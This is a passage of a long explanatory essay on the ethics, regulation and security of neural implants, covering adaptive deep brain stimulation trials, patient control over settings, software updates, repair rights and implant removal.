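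Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 19 early studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which adaptive stimulation improved movement by about 34 percent over constant stimulation and used 55 percent less energy. No larger trial at home has found an effect of that size on either measure.

That trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already doing well on constant stimulation. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, report that those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days on each, in random order, without knowing which was which. Patients kept diaries of the hours when their symptoms were controlled without troublesome dyskinesia. The trial aimed for at least half of them to lose less than a set amount of this time compared with constant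 stimulation. In the two-threshold mode, 91 percent of patients lost less than two hours a day, a cut-off the researchers chose afterwards, as did 79 percent in the single-threshold mode. The single-threshold mode used 15 percent less energy than constant stimulation. No serious problems with the device occurred during about ten months of follow-up.

These results show that most patients who could use the adaptive mode did not do much worse on it, but they are weaker evidence that it is better. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that patients knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation, and that a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their rhythm was too weak. The two-threshold mode added about 1.4 hours of good time a day on average, but 13 patients did worse on it while 22 did better.

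About 45 percent of the patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest these patients may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater feeling of control. If so, a clinician or program that chose settings only to maximise good hours would have gone against their wishes, even though their doctors regard good hours as a sound measure.

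Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom approved the system in January 2025 (Medtronic, 2025), and the FDA followed on 24 February. Medtronic called it the largest launch of brain-computer interface technology ever, citing more than 40,000 people with Percept devices, though far fewer will have used the adaptive mode. Many Percept users had received their implants years before, and new software could let those implants adjust themselves (the next section covers who may make such changes).

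Early routine use has been on a much smaller scale. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes eight patients who switched to the two-threshold mode. Their general well-being improved and six kept the new mode, though all eight knew which mode they were on. The team also had to correct cases in which interference had made the implant adapt wrongly.

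### Stopping a seizure without asking

The symptoms of Parkinson's disease usually change over minutes or hours, so a patient has time to notice a bad adjustment and object, but epileptic seizures can develop in seconds. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, Lu and Miao (2026) describe responsive neurostimulation, in which an implant monitors the brain's electrical activity for the pattern that precedes or begins a patient's seizures. Usually within half a second of the pattern appearing, the implant sends brief pulses to the place where the seizures start. Among 324 patients, the median reduction in seizures after three years was 82 percent, and 41 percent had at least 90 percent fewer seizures. Changes in medication can also affect long-term figures like these, but the device's approval was based partly on a randomised trial.

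A self-adjusting implant acts too quickly for the patient to be asked before each pulse, and a person whose seizure is beginning may be unable to answer. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert, who observed that such a device needs no consent for each activation. The patient instead consents once to the policy the device follows, which makes that decision, and the ability to withdraw it, more important. Gilbert holds that patients should be able to deactivate the device at any time, even when it works well.

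Another kind of implant only predicts seizures and warns the patient, who can then sit down, stop cooking or take medication. This lets the patient decide how to respond, but as Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues noted in 2016, the patient then has to act on the warning in the safest way. Someone who ignores a warning during a job interview may be blamed for the seizure. An automatic device spares patients this responsibility. It also takes away less control than it might seem to, because an uncontrolled seizure can leave a person with no control.

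### How much control patients want

For *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again three and six months afterwards. Patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives. Over time, they wanted less control over the settings but felt more in control of their lives. The researchers had expected patients to want more control over the settings after living with the stimulator.

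For the 39 patients with complete recorded interviews, the researchers also sorted what people said they wanted:

| Control over the settings | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46% | 33% | 49% |
| None beyond switching it on and off | 54% | 59% | 77% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because many patients expressed several wishes, some of them in tension. One patient said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." Others trusted the team's expertise, or feared harming themselves or breaking the device.

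Patients whose sense of control over their lives rose most tended to lose more interest in controlling the stimulator, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.31). Neither change correlated with the improvement in their movement scores. Perhaps most patients had wanted to manage their days, and no longer cared much about the settings once someone else's choices let them do so. They may also have learned how complicated the settings were.

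All these patients had conventional stimulators, which clinicians adjusted at appointments after hearing how the patient felt. Patients who wanted "no control" were therefore leaving the settings to a clinician who listened to them, and they might not leave the settings to a program. The closest evidence comes from interviews and focus groups, cited by Merner and colleagues, in which 15 people who had received stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder were asked about self-adjusting ones. Most did not want sole or primary control and preferred the clinical team to have it.

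Averages also hide the people for whom stimulation goes badly. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 interview studies, most of them on deep brain stimulation. Many users described more independence and control over their lives, and some regarded the device as part of themselves. Others felt estranged from it, and one said, "I hate it! I wish I could pull it out!" In a 2006 study that Richter cites, patients with Parkinson's disease said they felt like a robot or an electric doll.

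How common such feelings are can't be determined from these studies, because the samples were small and the researchers were looking for the range of experience. None of the 36 studies followed users for more than a year, and few involved devices that adjust themselves. The cause is also disputed. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, report that some ethicists think the literature has built too much on a few cases. In these ethicists' view, patients may feel unlike themselves because their disease has progressed, their medication has changed, or they suddenly have to build a life without an illness that used to organise it. Families sometimes mourn traits that the patient is glad to have lost, which makes the changes harder to interpret.

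### When a patient asks to feel happier

Stimulation for one symptom can also change a person's mood, and some patients like the change. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses a man with a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder who asked for a higher setting because it made him feel happier. His doctor refused. *Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn Me Down*, a 2021 interview study of patients with Parkinson's disease included in Starke and colleagues' review, takes its title from a similar attitude.

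The argument for letting the patient choose the setting is that the mood is his. The doctor can measure tremor, but only the patient knows what it is like to live at each setting, and a setting, unlike an operation, can be reversed. Doctors also accept improved mood as a reason to continue many other treatments. If the higher setting is physically safe, refusing it seems to require a view about how happy a person ought to be, which medical training does not supply.

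The argument for giving the doctor control is that the current itself may be making the patient ask for more. Mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often feels excellent and can lead to ruinous decisions. Starke and colleagues describe patients who talked excessively or shopped compulsively. One later called the shopping "ridiculous". Another patient had both mania and depression after stimulation and attempted suicide. A doctor who raises the current whenever a patient feels good and wants more could leave the patient unable to judge whether to stop.

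Much therefore depends on whether the patient still wants the higher setting when he isn't on it. A clinician could return him to the lower setting for some weeks and ask again. They could also agree in advance on a trial period for the higher setting and on the signs that would end it, such as sleeplessness or unusual spending. If he makes the same request in both states and can explain what he would gain and risk, the doctor's case becomes much weaker. The doctor may still think that treating an illness does not include making someone happier than he was before it, but that is a disagreement about the purpose of medicine, not a reason to doubt the patient's judgement.

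Telling a benefit from a side effect is also less technical than the procedure for setting limits suggests. Starke and colleagues note that doctors may worry about more assertive behaviour in a patient with Parkinson's disease but count it as a success in one with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A clinician looking for the highest current with minimal side effects has to decide whether such a change is a side effect or a benefit.

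In some cases the waiting period does not solve the problem. Richter describes a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but left him in a permanent mania that drugs could not control. His doctors considered him unable to give informed consent while the device was on. He could decide with it off, but then his disease would be untreated. He chose stimulation. The philosopher Walter Glannon saw a paradox in this, because an autonomous decision to accept the treatment would take away the man's ability to make later decisions about it. Patients can partly address this by writing down before surgery what should happen if they become manic. Richter supports such instructions for untreatable mania, but would not follow an instruction to remove the implant from someone whose personality had merely changed.

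### Which decisions a person can hand over

To help settle when automatic decisions are acceptable, Richter distinguishes three levels of autonomy. A system with operational autonomy chooses the means to a fixed goal. A system with strategic autonomy also chooses or ranks goals within a general framework, as a self-driving car might choose a detour to arrive sooner. Moral autonomy means recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, and Richter argues that only persons have it. People can hand over almost all operational decisions, and strategic ones as long as they can understand, challenge and interrupt what the system does. On this view, giving a device more autonomy need not reduce the patient's.

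The seizure stimulator fits this well. It chooses when to send a pulse, but the patient's goal of fewer seizures stays the same. Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease mostly fits too, since the implant raises and lowers the current to control symptoms that the patient wants controlled. But setting its limits can involve a choice between goals. If a higher current steadies a patient's hands but slurs her speech, a watchmaker and a teacher might want different upper limits. The clinician makes that choice when setting the limits, perhaps without mentioning it. Richter's levels classify what the device does, so they can leave out a decision that another person has made on the patient's behalf.

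Depression is harder. Richter imagines a patient, Cora, whose implant detects signs of low mood and stimulates her brain to correct them. At a funeral, the implant cannot detect that her sadness is appropriate. By correcting it, the implant in effect chooses a goal for her, and she may not understand why she feels nothing. It could prompt her for permission each time, but that might mean several requests a day, and a severely depressed person may lack the will to agree. A pause button for particular occasions seems a better compromise, although Cora would have to foresee the occasion and remember to press it.

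The Dutch patient is the strongest counterexample to any simple use of the three levels. Glannon was already discussing his case in 2009, long before adaptive stimulators were on sale, so the device almost certainly ran at fixed settings and made no decisions. It still damaged his moral autonomy more than a seizure implant that acts constantly without the patient's input would. A device's effect on a person's judgement depends heavily on where and how strongly it stimulates, and only partly on how much it decides for itself. Richter's principle, that delegation is acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy, still holds in this case. But whether delegation is acceptable then depends mostly on that condition, and the levels alone cannot show when a device has met it.

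He also argues that patients can feel like robots only if they still have an autonomous self to compare that feeling with. This seems right, so the complaint doesn't prove that stimulation has destroyed the person's agency. This is little comfort, though, because a person can keep enough of a self to notice that something is wrong and still be unable to fix it.

Kellmeyer and colleagues asked when a device should be able to override a person, and vice versa. They wrote in 2016 that the criteria had yet to be developed, and Richter still quotes them on this ten years later. He suggests that the device should act by itself when a decision is urgent and the patient has no time to gather information, and that patients should be able to override it whenever they have time and understand the consequences.

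This works for a seizure, but urgency is not enough on its own. A device that acts first should also have a brief and reversible effect, and the patient should have agreed to it while able to judge. A pulse that lasts a fraction of a second meets these conditions. A change that lifts someone's mood for a week does not, because by the time he comes to review it, the stimulation may have altered how he judges it. It is also one thing for a device to act before the patient can speak, and another for it to continue after he has told it to stop. The second needs a much stronger justification, such as immediate danger to other people, and even then a human being should probably make the decision. (Who is liable if an automatic decision goes wrong is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

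### What stimulation cannot do to a mind

Nobody can currently use an implant to put a particular thought, belief or intention into a person's head. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Kozai (2026) describes what happens when researchers stimulate the brain areas that handle touch and sight. One electrode in the hand area produces buzzing in a finger, the next tapping, and another coolness. In the visual area, each electrode produces a small spot of light or darkness, and the spots do not combine into a picture. Researchers may work for months to produce a single sensation that fades in about a minute, and they can learn what the person felt only by asking.

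Nearby cells take part in many different activities, but a pulse of current makes them fire together, without the pattern that would make their firing meaningful. Kozai estimates that creating an artificial world covering every sense would take millions of electrodes, too many to fit in the skull without destroying much of the brain.

But an implant can influence a person without conveying anything so specific. The Dutch patient's stimulator gave him no new beliefs, but it changed his mood so much that his doctors no longer trusted his decisions. Stimulation can make people more driven, more irritable or less cautious, which may change their choices. Nobody can aim these effects at one particular choice, so a patient who starts shopping compulsively still picks out the items himself.

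A self-adjusting implant would need a reliable signal of what a person feels before it could "nudge" a healthy mood. This is at least one practical obstacle, although *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that none separates such nudging from treating a mood disorder. Gobeil and colleagues find that some slower rhythms in the subthalamic nucleus seem to reflect depression and problems with impulse control, but they consider it uncertain whether these signals can be used to steer stimulation. Lu and Miao describe an adaptive treatment for depression in which a signal from the amygdala triggers the stimulator. It brought one patient rapid and lasting relief, but her clinicians had to find a signal specific to her, so the same settings could not simply be used in someone else's implant. A clinician can already change a patient's mood without such a signal by turning up a conventional stimulator.

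## Who can change an implant's software

When new software lets an existing Percept stimulator adjust its own current, the clinician sets the limits, but only Medtronic can change the rule the software follows. Wearers have a say in some stages of such a software change but not others.

### From the company's decision to the wearer's body

The manufacturer initiates updates, which may close a security hole, improve a decoder or drop a feature. Wearers can request changes, and Xu, for example, might ask Neuracle for finer finger movements, but they have no vote on what changes.

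The company then makes the first judgement about whether a regulator must review the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the US rules. For devices that need full approval, as high-risk implants generally do, the manufacturer must normally apply again before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it need only keep a record and mention them in its periodic reports.

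Next, the company signs the software. A digital signature is a number that the company computes from the software with a secret key. The implant carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone alters the software after signing, the check fails. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that devices refuse any update that fails this check. This stops criminals from changing the software, but it also stops the wearer's hospital and the wearer herself, even if she is a good programmer.

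The signed software usually has to pass through another machine, such as a phone or a clinic's programmer. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, recommend checking the software at download, transfer and installation. They also want the implant to recover by itself if an update fails, because resetting a disabled brain implant may require surgery.

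| Step | Who decides | The wearer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the change | Manufacturer | Can ask or complain |
| Review | Manufacturer, then regulator if the change needs approval | None |
| Signing | Manufacturer | None |
| Delivery | Manufacturer, often through a clinic | Told, if the notice reaches them |
| Installation | Clinician or wearer, or nobody if it is automatic | Asked, or bypassed if it is automatic |
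| Return to an older version | Manufacturer | Can ask |

Updates carry their own risks, so it matters whether anyone asks the wearer before installing one. In 2017 the FDA confirmed security weaknesses in 465,000 pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. MIT's 2026 essay *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* uses the case to argue for open code. Patients received the repair, an update, at a clinic. Based on the company's earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003 percent chance that it would completely disable a pacemaker, which would be about 14 devices if every patient accepted. Nobody had reported an attack that harmed a patient. Most people would probably still accept the update, but someone whose heart depends on the pacemaker for every beat could reasonably hesitate.

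Automatic installation would take that choice away. The usual argument for it is that an unpatched computer endangers other people's computers. This argument is weaker for an implant, because its faults mostly threaten the wearer, but it becomes stronger if an attacker could use the implant to reach other devices. The FDA raises that risk even for simple equipment.

Wearers may also want to undo an update. The FDA advises against returning to older versions because attackers can exploit security holes that the newer one closed. Schroder and colleagues want implants to be able to return to a stable version when an update goes wrong. The two positions are compatible because the company can sign a permission for an exceptional return, as the FDA suggests. But a wearer whose only reason is that they did better with the old software has to persuade the company to allow it.

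### When the update is a learning model

A conventional update changes instructions that an engineer can read. To update a learning model, the company may leave the instructions the same and replace the weights, the numbers that the model learned from data. Nobody can tell from the weights how a new decoder will process a particular person's signals, so the company has to test it.

An update can raise average accuracy and still make the device worse for some wearers. Suppose a new decoder raises accuracy by 5 percentage points for 80 of 100 wearers and lowers it by 5 points for the other 20. The average rises by 3 points, so the update passes a test based on the average. Even wearers whose measured accuracy rises may have to relearn some of their control. The man in Natraj's study improved partly because his decoder stayed fixed while he adapted to it.

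Applying for approval each time would be slow for companies that often retrain their models, so in December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. It lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, a description of future changes that the FDA reviews together with the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again. Under the August 2025 version of the FDA's guidance, the plan should include the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

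Suppose a company sells an implant that turns attempted speech into text. Its plan might allow it to retrain the decoder every three months on new recordings. Each version would have to get at least 95 percent of words right on recordings from people and hospitals whose data was not used in training. The assessment would weigh fewer errors overall against the risk of more errors for people with unusual speech. If the FDA approved the plan, the company could release four new decoders a year without applying again. An update that also decoded imagined speech would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

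The FDA can require the company to update the device's instructions as the device changes and to notify people if it doesn't work as intended under the plan. These powers can ensure that wearers hear about a change, but they don't include a right to refuse it. A better plan for an implant would test each new decoder on the wearer's own recordings before installing it, and keep the old one if it performed better. This seems compatible with the law's purpose and would protect the 20 wearers in the example.

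A model can also keep learning while it is in use. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this adaptive mode with a locked one, in which the model stays fixed between releases. A locked model has version numbers, and the company can test each version on the same data. An adaptive model can fit itself to the wearer sooner, but it may change without those tests, learn from data that an attacker has tampered with, or treat its own outputs as evidence. That last fault could lead a decoder to mistake a copilot's errors for the wearer's intentions.

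With an adaptive model, there is also no obvious time to ask for consent, because the decoder can change slightly between Monday and Friday without anyone releasing an update. The wearer can agree only to the learning process and its limits, much as a patient with a seizure implant agrees to a stimulation policy rather than to each pulse.

The FDA's guidance allows plans for both kinds of model, but strongly encourages makers of implants to discuss theirs with the agency early. Most of the agency's experience with AI is in radiology, which accounted for 1,039 of the 1,357 entries that Chase and colleagues counted in its list of AI-enabled devices in September 2025. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at a scan again, a wearer who doubts a decoder has no other way to read their own brain signals.

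### What US law requires of connected devices

The main US security rule for devices that can go online is section 524B of the same law. Congress passed it in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions to the FDA since 29 March 2023. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so an implant can fall under the law without ever going online by itself. A Bluetooth radio counts, as does a USB port that only a technician uses, or a magnetic coil that passes data between an implant and its programmer.

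The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them. It must patch known, unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule that it can justify, and must offer patches as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list every software component, including commercial and open-source ones. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital can then check which of its devices contain it.

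The FDA reissued its guidance on these duties on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the revision as minor, meant to match new quality-management rules that had taken effect the day before. The guidance is advisory, but the duties in section 524B are binding, and a company that fails to maintain its device's security commits an offence under the act. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) says security failings may also expose manufacturers to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

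This law does little for some wearers. It covers applications to sell a device, so it does not apply to US trials of implants such as Neuralink's and Synchron's. For those trials, the FDA only makes recommendations. Devices already on sale in March 2023 come under the law only when their makers apply for approval of a change. The law also requires companies to make patches available, but it does not establish who decides whether to install them.

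### Keeping strangers out and letting doctors in

The FDA recommends that someone who steals a patient's login should be unable to change a drug dose or run the manufacturer's maintenance routines. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the patient's login neither power, but then the patient can't do these things either. Schroder and colleagues propose letting wearers block or reset logins, choose whether each login can change settings or only view data, remove devices they no longer trust, and switch off the wireless connection. This would let wearers decide who can access the implant, but not how its algorithm works.

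Strict limits on who can change an implant's settings can be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a woman with a brain stimulator becomes confused while travelling abroad, and a doctor suspects the stimulation is the cause. The doctor has no login, her neurologist is asleep in another time zone, and she cannot remember her password.

A central database of emergency keys would help if the hospital could reach it, but a thief who broke in would get the keys to thousands of implants. A key on a card or bracelet works without a network, though the patient could lose it and someone else could copy it. The implant could also give access to anyone who holds a reader against the patient's skin. The FDA describes a related idea, in which a programmer gets extra powers through a very short-range signal that a distant radio cannot imitate. A stranger on a crowded train might get close enough to misuse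 this kind of access, but could not do so from another country or to many people at once.

What the emergency login allows also matters. Doctors have long been able to make many pacemakers beat at a fixed rate by holding a magnet over them, with no password. This doesn't let them reprogram the device, but it puts it into a state they understand. A brain stimulator could have a similar preset that the patient's clinician has chosen as safe for them. Touch access limited to such a preset seems the best compromise, provided that the implant records each use and tells the wearer afterwards. The FDA recommends that devices keep a trusted default configuration, but one that only an authorised user can restore, which excludes the emergency doctor.

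### Locks that must last as long as the implant

Schroder and colleagues put the working life of a brain implant at 12 to 15 years, so one implanted in late 2026 may still be in use around 2040. The FDA recommends cryptography that experts expect to remain strong throughout that time. But in a 2020 survey that Schroder and colleagues cite, seven leading devices did not encrypt their data, largely because encryption uses power.

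Digital signatures rely on mathematical problems meant to be too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the ones behind the most widely used signatures, and Chase and colleagues warn that an attacker could then forge software updates and take complete control of a device. Replacement algorithms exist, but they can need more memory, more power and longer messages, all of which are hard to accommodate in an implant.

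An implant's design determines whether it can switch to new cryptographic algorithms. If a clinician can reprogram it from outside the body and it has enough spare memory, the manufacturer can send the new algorithm as an update. If reprogramming requires physical access, replacing the cryptography requires an operation, and Chase and colleagues think surgeons are unlikely to operate for that reason alone. Surgery would put the patient at risk to prevent an attack that might never happen.

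The replacement signature check also has to be installed before attackers can forge the old signature. The implant uses the old check to verify the new one, so after that point a fake repair would pass as easily as a genuine one. The problem is smaller for designs that keep most of their electronics outside the body, as NEO does with its decoder, because the wearer can swap the external unit.

### People who wrote their own insulin software

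The best-documented case of wearers controlling an algorithm comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. Many people with the condition wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. Until the mid-2010s, most had to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves, including at night.

Dana Lewis, an American with type 1 diabetes, began in 2013 by trying to make her glucose alarm loud enough to wake her. She and her collaborators went on to write a program that controlled her pump, and in 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS, the Open Artificial Pancreas System. In a simplified version of such a program, the correction is

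extra insulin = (predicted glucose − target glucose) / sensitivity

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. If the program predicts 12 millimoles per litre, the target is 6 and one unit lowers glucose by 3, the person needs 2 extra units. OpenAPS supplies the correction by raising the pump's background rate for a short period, then recalculates when the next reading arrives. If the program crashes, the pump soon returns to its normal rate. The wearer sets the target and the maximum rate, which in Percept's case a clinician would do.

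The builders needed a pump that their program could control, and they could use some older Medtronic pumps because these accepted radio commands without proper security. This flaw let some patients control their own treatment, but it also exposed users of the pumps to interference by strangers. Schroder and colleagues cite researchers who had demonstrated a remote attack on an insulin pump in 2011. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled its vulnerable pumps, and the FDA reported that the company had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using them.

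MIT's essay cites a 2022 randomised trial by Burnside and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as proof that the OpenAPS algorithm is safe and effective. The trial followed 97 children and adults in New Zealand for 24 weeks. By the end, people whose pumps ran the algorithm had their glucose in the target range 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people with a sensor and pump but no automation. After adjustment for differences at the start, the gain was about 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

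This is strong evidence that patients can produce good control software, but weaker evidence about any one home-built system, since the researchers supplied the equipment and supported the participants. The trial also did not compare the algorithm with a commercial automated system.

In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised combinations of diabetes devices after one user received an insulin overdose and needed medical treatment. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that a non-profit organisation had developed from a program written by users. Clearance allowed doctors to prescribe the app and made one organisation answerable for it, but users cannot freely alter the cleared version. Companies also brought out their own automated systems. Medtronic's first, approved in the United States in 2016, let wearers raise its glucose target temporarily for exercise but not lower it.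 OpenAPS users did not have this restriction.

Brain implants would be harder to manage in this way. People with diabetes can check their glucose within minutes of a change and compare results with thousands of others, but a person with a brain stimulator may have no such measure of mood or judgement, and the software may be changing the faculties they would use to judge its effects. Even with OpenAPS, most users did not write the program. They followed instructions from a small group of volunteers, whom they trusted instead of a company, though they could inspect the code and stop using it at any time.

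### Owning the code that moves a body

MIT's essay proposes that any company seeking FDA approval for a high-risk neural interface should deposit its source code, model weights and compiler keys with a public trust. The trust would keep these sealed while the company supported the device. If the company went bankrupt, ended support or shut down its servers, everything deposited would enter the public domain. Basic walking, grasping and speaking would also have to work without a network connection. A later section covers what happens to wearers when support ends.

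Science Corporation, which develops brain-computer interfaces, makes broader promises in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and Patients' Rights*, which its chief legal officer wrote in July 2024. The company says a device should belong fully to its owner, who should control how it is repaired or modified and by whom. Its core features should work offline, and the owner should not need a subscription to use all its functions.

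MIT's proposal would not help wearers while the manufacturer stayed in business, however badly it treated them. Science Corporation's principles would apply from the day of purchase, but they are voluntary, and the company has an interest in looking trustworthy to patients and regulators. The principles also do not explain how an owner would install modified software on an implant that accepts only software signed by the manufacturer.

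Both support offline operation, and the case for it is strong. Chase and colleagues note that a 2021 ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. Those patients could go to another hospital, but that would not help someone whose legs depended on the server to work.

Repair rights are more controversial because they could make implants less safe. Attackers could study published code for weaknesses. A well-meaning volunteer could release a fix that has not been tested in a trial, and it could help one wearer but injure another. MIT's essay counters that secrecy did not protect the 465,000 pacemakers, whose flaws stayed hidden in closed code for years. It also argues that many independent engineers would find and repair faults faster than one company.

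The pacemaker case shows that secrecy is an unreliable defence, but it doesn't show that openness is enough. OpenAPS had a large community of users who tested it on themselves. An abandoned implant with 50 wearers might attract three volunteers, or none. Even three volunteers with the code could do more for those wearers than a company that no longer exists, so the safety objection is much weaker once support ends.

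Repairing an implant that checks signatures requires the signing key as well as the published code. If the key were also public, anyone could sign an update, even a malicious one, for every implant of that model. A trustee could instead keep the key and sign only updates that independent engineers had reviewed. Or each implant could let its owner add their own key through a deliberate step that requires touching the device. An owner's mistakes would then affect only that owner, and a remote attacker could not add a key. Letting owners add keys comes closer to real ownership, but a clinician might refuse to treat someone whose implant ran unfamiliar software.

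Releasing model weights also poses a privacy risk, because a company may have trained them on recordings from many wearers. Chase and colleagues describe attacks that can reveal whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set, so releasing the weights to rescue one group of wearers could expose private information about others. A trust could reduce the risk by giving each wearer only the decoder for their own implant, or by testing how much the weights reveal before releasing them.

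## Who may switch an implant off or take it out

A wearer's say over settings and software matters only while the implant works. Its use can end because the wearer no longer wants it, it has broken or made them ill, a trial is over, or the company has stopped supporting it. The person who decides to end its use is often not the one who pays.

| Why it ends | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
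| The wearer wants it off or out | Wearer, though removal needs a willing surgeon | Usually the health insurer or the wearer; sometimes a trial sponsor |
| Infection, side effects or a broken part | Clinician recommends, wearer consents | Usually the insurer if the device is approved; often the wearer if it is experimental |
| The trial ends | Sponsor, under the trial's plan | Sponsor until the trial ends; afterwards often the wearer |
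| The company fails or drops the product | Managers, creditors or a buyer | Often the wearer |

Adults who can judge their own situation may generally refuse further treatment, so they can have an implant switched off. But stopping can be dangerous. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on explantation, the surgical removal of an implant. They found reports of people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died after surgeons removed their stimulators, because their symptoms returned violently and their heart rate and blood pressure became unstable. Two other patients' symptoms returned severely when they could not afford an emergency replacement.

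When the reason is medical, the doctor usually proposes removal, and the patient may not feel free to object. Frédéric Gilbert and his co-authors call this "forced explantation". They argue that consent to an implant is not consent to its removal, so someone who accepted the risk of infection beforehand may still refuse to have an infected implant removed. Gilbert has described a woman with severe depression who attempted suicide after receiving a stimulator, then refused when her doctors advised removing it. Vooijs and colleagues reply that the charge of coercion seems to leave out doctors' duty to prevent unnecessary harm. A doctor can surely argue hard for removal without coercing anyone. But the implant may be affecting the judgement that the doctor is supposed to respect, as with the Dutch patient whose stimulator made him manic.

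If an implant is defective, its maker may have to pay for the surgery to replace it, at least in the European Union. The law firm Noerr describes an opinion in which an Advocate General advised the EU's Court of Justice to hold manufacturers liable for precautionary replacement surgery, even when the patient asked for it, as long as the defect was the cause.

Participants have less protection after a trial ends. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance* that most participants in neural implant trials keep a deactivated device in their bodies. Others run theirs until the battery dies, keep receiving support, or have the implant removed. One person whose depression had lifted in a trial said, "If this turns off, I get sick again." Even a dead implant can complicate an MRI scan, and having a brain stimulator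 can disqualify a person from later trials. Insurers often refuse to pay for maintenance or removal because the device is experimental, and consent forms often make participants responsible for whatever their insurer won't cover.

### What researchers know about removal

Vooijs and colleagues found 100 publications that discussed removing implants from the brain or spinal cord. Many gave more than one reason for removal:

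| Subject discussed in connection with removal | Publications out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Medical complications of any kind | 83 |
| Infection | 67 |
| Hardware faults | 44 |
| Lack or loss of benefit | 26 |
| The patient's autonomy | 12 |
| The patient's identity | 7 |
| Changes in thinking or behaviour | 6 |
| Legal reasons | 2 |
| Privacy or neural data | 0 |

These figures count publications, so they can't show how often each reason leads to a removal. They also reflect who wrote the papers, since 77 came from medical journals. Sixty-six papers concerned deep brain stimulators and only seven concerned brain-computer interfaces. Surgeons routinely record infections, but few researchers asked wearers why they wanted an implant out, or whether they had wanted to keep it. Autonomy may therefore matter in many more removals than the 12 papers suggest.

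Even the basic terms are unclear. Only three publications defined explantation, and in 44 the word could also cover repairs, battery changes or putting in a new system. Five studies of spinal cord stimulators included patients whose pain had gone under "lack of benefit". Reported infection rates ranged from 1.6 to 46.7 percent.

The costs of removal are somewhat better documented. One study put the average cost of removing a deep brain stimulator at 12,729 dollars. Another found that removing an infected pulse generator cost 29,301 euros, compared with 9,499 for saving it. Doctors therefore have a financial reason as well as a medical one to try saving the device first. None of the studies systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal, so it is hard to say how common lasting distress is.

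Tu finds little data from BCIs that surgeons have removed. The reported harms Tu lists include the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. Tu proposes recording the same few facts about every implant, from before surgery until the end of its use, so that researchers can compare designs. Until someone does this, a person considering a BCI can't get a reliable estimate of what removal would involve ten years later.

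### Second Sight's retinal implants

The American company Second Sight sold eye implants that gave artificial vision to people blinded by a genetic disease. In its Argus II system, a camera on a pair of glasses sent low-resolution video to a small processor, which passed signals to an implant on the retina. More than 350 people received one of the company's implants. The vision was crude, but many valued it. Ross Doerr, who had his operation in 2019, remembered seeing the lights of Christmas trees that winter.

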